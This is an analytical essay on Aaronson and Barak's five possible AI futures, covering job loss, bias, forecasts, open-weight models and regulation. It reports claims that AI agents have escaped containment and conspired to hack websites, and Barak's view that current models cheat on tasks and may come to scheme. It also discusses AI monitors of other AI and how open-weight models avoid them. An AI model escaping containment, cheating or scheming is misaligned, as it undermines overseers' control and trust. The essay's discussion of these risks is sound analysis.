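Another reader, Han, asked what would happen to people who were less efficient than AI at every job, and whether society would subsidize them. Aaronson replied that no "capitalism czar" insists on efficiency. He said people lose work because customers are free to buy AI products and services instead of human ones, so the problem, to the extent there is one, "is with us". He admitted that this would be little comfort to the millions whose jobs were at risk, and mentioned that the politician Andrew Yang and others had proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He hoped AI would eventually meet people's material needs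 so cheaply that hobbies and vocations could replace jobs.

Aaronson and Baker were explaining different things. Customers' choices help determine who loses work, while property rules and taxes help determine who keeps the money that replaces the lost wages. A government could therefore change the outcome and still leave customers free to buy AI. In the first illustration, the 20 workers without jobs had earned 10 in total and the owners gained 40, so a 25% tax on that gain would replace all the lost wages.

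A third reader, Tyson, doubted that the people in control would be so generous. He thought a few people would end up owning everything, because those with only a little capital would gradually sell it to those with more. Almost everyone else would live on a basic income, and the elite would have reasons to keep it low, since desperate people work harder and obey orders. The economic harms would then also weaken people's ability to disobey, because those who live on a government payment have no work to withhold in a strike. A basic income could prevent poverty, but it would protect people's freedom only if they could still vote out a government that threatened to cut it.

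### How inequality and bias could become permanent

AI could entrench inequality without anyone intending it. A hiring program trained on a company's past decisions may learn the prejudices behind them. Removing race or sex from the data may not help, because an address or a school can reveal much the same information. Errors can also go uncorrected. If a lender's program wrongly rejects people from one neighborhood, they never get the loans that would have shown they could repay.

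Copies of one program tend to make the same mistakes, just as they tend to follow the same instructions. If ten companies each had an independent 50% chance of unfairly rejecting a good applicant, all ten would do so about 0.1% of the time. If they all used the same program, the figure would be 50%.

Researchers can test for this kind of bias by giving a program pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. They should also test the human recruiters it replaces, because a biased program might still be fairer than they were. An inspector can run thousands of test applications through a program far more easily than through a human manager, but companies have to permit such tests and act on the results. In the essay's comments, Barak expected politicians to give discrimination a lower priority than economic competitiveness and jobs.

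The ADP payroll records cannot show whether AI discriminates, because they cover employees but not rejected applicants. They are more useful for studying inequality between groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women's jobs are more exposed to AI on average, though this does not mean that women have lost more jobs. They also found that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice, while it fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer young people will get the practice that now protects their older colleagues, and a temporary fall in hiring could put them at a lasting disadvantage.

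## How AI-Dystopia differs from the other four worlds, and what rules each calls for

Unlike AI-Fizzle, AI-Dystopia requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Biased software, lost entry-level jobs and purchased location data can harm people even if AI changes society very little, so these harms could occur in AI-Fizzle too.

### AI-Fizzle and the evidence of 2026

In 2023 a reader called NoGo asked Aaronson how likely AI-Fizzle was. Aaronson replied that some of his friends thought it too unlikely to list, but he kept it because training data might run out. He said companies were already using almost the whole public internet. Even with more computation, their models might only recombine existing ideas from it, and might never produce revolutionary new science without a new approach to AI. He saw some evidence against this in GPT-4, which seemed to have gained more understanding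 than GPT-3 from the same amount of data, but he said nobody knew where the limit was.

AI has since made major discoveries in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described 372 results that OpenAI had obtained with its models and released on October 6. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another is a way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in about *n*^2.25 steps, down from about *n*^2.37. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found OpenAI's paper horribly written but said the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", which is hard to dismiss as recombining existing ideas. A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution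 of prime numbers, followed in November. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Levent Alpöge had obtained it with Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts without more human-written text, whereas a new drug must be tested on patients. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. The proofs refute the claim that AI can never go beyond its training data, but AI could still fail to transform the economy.

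AI could also fizzle because it costs more than it is worth. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen an average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold drop. That drop is exceptional, since the average rate would give only a 47-fold drop in 18 months. The average comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*.

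Customers have not saved nearly as much. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a unit of AI text, adjusted for the quality of the model, fell by about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the extra text offsets the lower unit price. Zhu's finding is compatible with Roodman's, because Roodman measured the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while many customers move to models that do more work.

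AI companies' finances don't settle the question. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In May, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put yearly revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any large public technology company. Customers clearly value the products, but revenue per employee is a poor measure of profit at companies that spend so much on computing.

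Barak suggested in 2023 that changes in GDP could help tell the worlds apart. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% doubles in less than three. US growth was still in single digits in 2026, so the economy shows no sign yet of the explosive change in Singularia or Paperclipalypse.

GDP is much less useful for telling AI-Fizzle from AI-Dystopia. The industrial revolution raised growth gradually over generations, so a few years of ordinary growth would not rule out a change of that size. A boom could also mislead, because a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, and apart from imported equipment that money counts toward GDP even if the AI later disappoints. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), Barak was unsure whether GDP would still make sense once AI had transformed the economy.

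Papadimitriou and other commenters thought existing AI is nearly enough to cause the harms of AI-Dystopia. If so, a stall in AI progress would not prevent those harms. Tyson made a similar argument and added that nobody could prove a stall was permanent. A society that AI had already damaged would also be less able to cope when progress resumed. On this view, rules against AI-Dystopia are worth having even if AI-Fizzle looks likely.

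### Futurama and the politics of the label

When a reader called Sam asked which world the present most resembled, Aaronson answered that it was AI-Fizzle by definition, because the worlds describe changes from the present. He added that, judged by the speed of progress, it was Futurama or AI-Dystopia, "depending on your politics". The essay similarly contrasts people who emphasize that modern civilization has lifted billions out of poverty with those who look at its remaining inequality and call it a capitalist dystopia.

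The commenter who prompted Aaronson to call AI-Dystopia politically loaded had divided it into an "anarchic" version, where fake news destroys trust, and an "authoritarian" one, where governments monitor and censor people. The commenter thought the American left feared anarchy most and the right feared authoritarian control. They also warned that governments could use the fear of anarchy to justify control.

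Aaronson and Barak's list of harms is much closer to the authoritarian version. It includes surveillance and the loss of people who can refuse orders, but not disinformation. The essay mentions deepfakes under Futurama, where people get used to them. The two versions could also occur together. A commenter named Steve imagined elites whose AIs feed rival groups different facts and provoke fights between them, so that the disorder keeps the elites in power.

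Barak later offered a clearer way to separate Futurama from AI-Dystopia. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, also from July 2026, he argued that a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy because voters in economic pain would force the government to act. If he is right, the loss of democracy matters more than the number of jobs AI takes. His argument is weaker if wealth buys political power, which he lists among the dangers. A rich minority could then block the response he expects even if elections continued.

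### Whether capable AI stays a tool

Futurama and AI-Dystopia both assume that people can keep very capable AI as a tool. John Lawrence Aspden, a commenter, doubted this. He could not imagine intelligent agents being content to serve as tools, and he could easily imagine people turning intelligent tools into agents. That left Singularia, Paperclipalypse and AI-Fizzle, the last because he could just about imagine a long stall in AI research. Since nobody knew how to reach Singularia deliberately, he thought the debate came down to the chance of reaching it by accident.

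People have turned tools into agents, as Aspden predicted. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. But an agent that books flights or audits tax returns on someone's orders is still a tool in the essay's sense. Another commenter, JimV, rejected the idea that intelligence brings desires with it. He pointed out that AlphaGo, though brilliant at Go, plays only because people programmed it to.

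By September 2026, Aaronson was much more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that even skeptics had once agreed on the signs that would justify panic, such as AI agents escaping containment, conspiring to hack websites and solving the greatest open problems in mathematics. He wrote that all this had now happened and that the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control, "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes.

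In his July post about 2030, Barak described the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat on a task or break common-sense rules to finish it, but it does not usually pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one model to monitor another without expecting them to conspire. He acknowledged that more capable models might start to scheme, and that testing for scheming would become harder.

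Aaronson's examples do not necessarily contradict this, because an agent could escape its container just to complete its assigned task. AI also still depends on people for hardware and money. For example, OpenAI used at least $15 million of computation to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. AI would depend less on people if it took over AI research, but Epoch AI's *The future of AI* notes that even millions of virtual researchers might make slow progress if they could not divide the work and combine their results efficiently.

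The commenter bystander thought the superintelligent worlds were fantasy, because any AI would need physical resources to do anything. Aaronson asked him to concede that the worlds are points on a continuum, and that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia. Bystander replied that extreme AI-Dystopia might resemble Paperclipalypse to someone without power, but that preventing it would take completely different action. This difference in prevention is a good reason to keep the categories separate even if their outcomes are similar.

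Christopher, another commenter, described a dystopia in which nobody is in control. A dictator might build a fully automated police state and die without a successor, and the machines would keep following his orders. Companies might also own one another in a loop, with no human shareholders, and keep accumulating factories without paying anyone. The AI in these examples is not superintelligent and has no wish to rule. Christopher grouped them with AI-Dystopia, which fits the flowchart, although no tiny elite grows rich in either example. They also show that Barak's obedient workforce can remain dangerous after the person giving the orders is gone.

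Barak has come to question whether Singularia is good. In "All Watched Over" he discusses a suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI systems might decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak thinks such an AI would be rather close to a benevolent dictator. In the post about 2030 he says rule by AI or by a small unelected group would not be a good future, even if people were materially well off. By that standard, Singularia has the same central political fault as AI-Dystopia.

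### Forecasts of the five worlds

Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities for the five worlds, but forecasters have. In the essay's comments, Dan S of the forecasting site Metaculus asked them to help judge, at some future date, which world had arrived. Aaronson declined, and Barak joked that he had little hope Metaculus would survive if civilization did not recognizably continue. Metaculus opened the question anyway, as *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Manifold, where people bet play money, has a similar question, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*

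| World | Metaculus, 2025 | Manifold, undated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% |

These Metaculus figures come from 230 forecasters. Later in 2025, 245 forecasters put AI-Dystopia at 26.3%. Forecasters on the two sites disagree most about how well people would handle powerful tools. If the outcome is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, the figures in the table imply a 48% chance of AI-Dystopia on Metaculus and 20% on Manifold.

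None of these numbers is strong evidence. Metaculus plans to settle its question in 2050, and Manifold's moderators are supposed to settle theirs in 2150 based on their own opinion, so nobody will know soon whether the forecasts were accurate. The creator of an older Manifold market, *Which AI future will we get?*, called it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. He or she planned to use the market's own probabilities to help decide the answer, which gives traders a reason to guess what other traders think.

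The forecasts also conflict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) noted that Metaculus gave Paperclipalypse an 11% chance, which seemed to require human extinction before 2050. But the site's direct question about extinction by 2100 stood at only 1.5%, even though that period includes the years before 2050. The post's guess was that different people had answered the two questions.

### Rules for worlds that nobody can predict

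Aaronson and Barak thought regulation would matter little in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its main purpose would be to stop society from sliding into AI-Dystopia. They recommended antitrust law and open science, so that a few corporations or governments could not keep AI to themselves. They still wanted some limits, such as drug-style trials before mass deployment and delays to some releases. But they compared AI to cryptography, which most academic experts want ordinary citizens to have even though criminals can use it too.

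Singularia would need no rules, except perhaps ones to bring it about sooner. Against Paperclipalypse, Aaronson and Barak thought anything short of a worldwide ban enforced by military power might be futile, since ordinary rules would delay the end by a few years at most. They suggested that people might therefore concentrate on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse was. A reader called Bruno objected that a few extra years would be a huge gain, as for a patient with a terminal illness. Researchers could also use the time. Barak wrote in July 2026 that the most compelling reason for a pause in AI development was to let safety research catch up, and that a pause governments could verify should remain an option.

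Jisk, another commenter, had a more serious objection. He believed the world was heading for Singularia or Paperclipalypse, which would make antitrust law and open science nearly the worst rules possible. They would keep several developers in a close race, so the first to reach each dangerous new ability would probably be a company that had skimped on safety checks. He thought Microsoft and Google were already in such a race.

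Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI could justify opposite rules. Because experts disagreed about which worlds were plausible, he wanted regulation to move slowly, and said he was still trying to "gain more knowledge and try to avoid immediate harms". By October 2026 he had become less patient, and wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to press AI companies to pace their progress and prevent a catastrophe. That moves him closer to Jisk's position on speed, but not necessarily on secrecy. A safety requirement that applied to every developer could slow the race without giving one company a monopoly. It could still favor the companies already in the lead, which Barak compares to the way the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested nuclear weapons.

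Barak ranked discrimination below competitiveness and jobs because he expected economics to drive regulation regardless of what anyone wanted. He ranked disinformation equal to discrimination, and everything else far below both. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not fit this ranking well, because it was about military use and surveillance.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to the essay's remedy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced AI. A company that stops improving its model therefore cannot keep its customers for long. Journalists and opposition parties can use open models without permission from a government or a large company.

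Open-weight models weaken corporate monopolies, but they also remove the protection that a supplier's refusal to provide a model might have given. A secret police force could download a model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer would have no contract to cancel and could not see how the police used the model. Open weights also do little to distribute computing power. A citizen and a government can download the same file, but the citizen may run one copy while the government fills a data center with them.

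Barak's two posts of July 2026 deal with this conflict differently. "All Watched Over" defends decentralization. He compares today's AI to the expensive mainframes of the 1960s, which personal computers later displaced. But AI is getting larger, not smaller, so the few organizations that can afford it might capture all the economic value it creates. He worries that this concentration could be the "default path", and regrets that the United States is falling behind on open-weight models. He wants nobody to have a monopoly on intelligence, and warns that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies, to take away people's freedom.

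The post about 2030 gives more weight to the case for control. Barak explains that restricting access can prevent a terrorist attack but also concentrate power, while wide access can spread power but also make an attack easier. He opposes broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks and accepts narrow ones against measurable risks. He also thinks it is more important to give courts, legislatures and the press strong AI for oversight than to train models to resist a seizure of power. He remains optimistic overall, but if AI does turn out badly, he expects a "hot mess" of job losses, smaller accidents, distrust and international rivalry rather than a single takeover.

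The posts agree that power should be widely shared, but the safeguards in the post about 2030 are hard to combine with the open models that "All Watched Over" favors. Barak proposes that companies offer advanced AI to the public and use other AI systems to monitor its use for signs of an attack. These monitors would follow strict rules about what they may report, and no human would read the data. A government could still pressure a company to change those rules, turning the monitors into a means of surveillance. The monitors also work only where the company runs the model, so people can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model.
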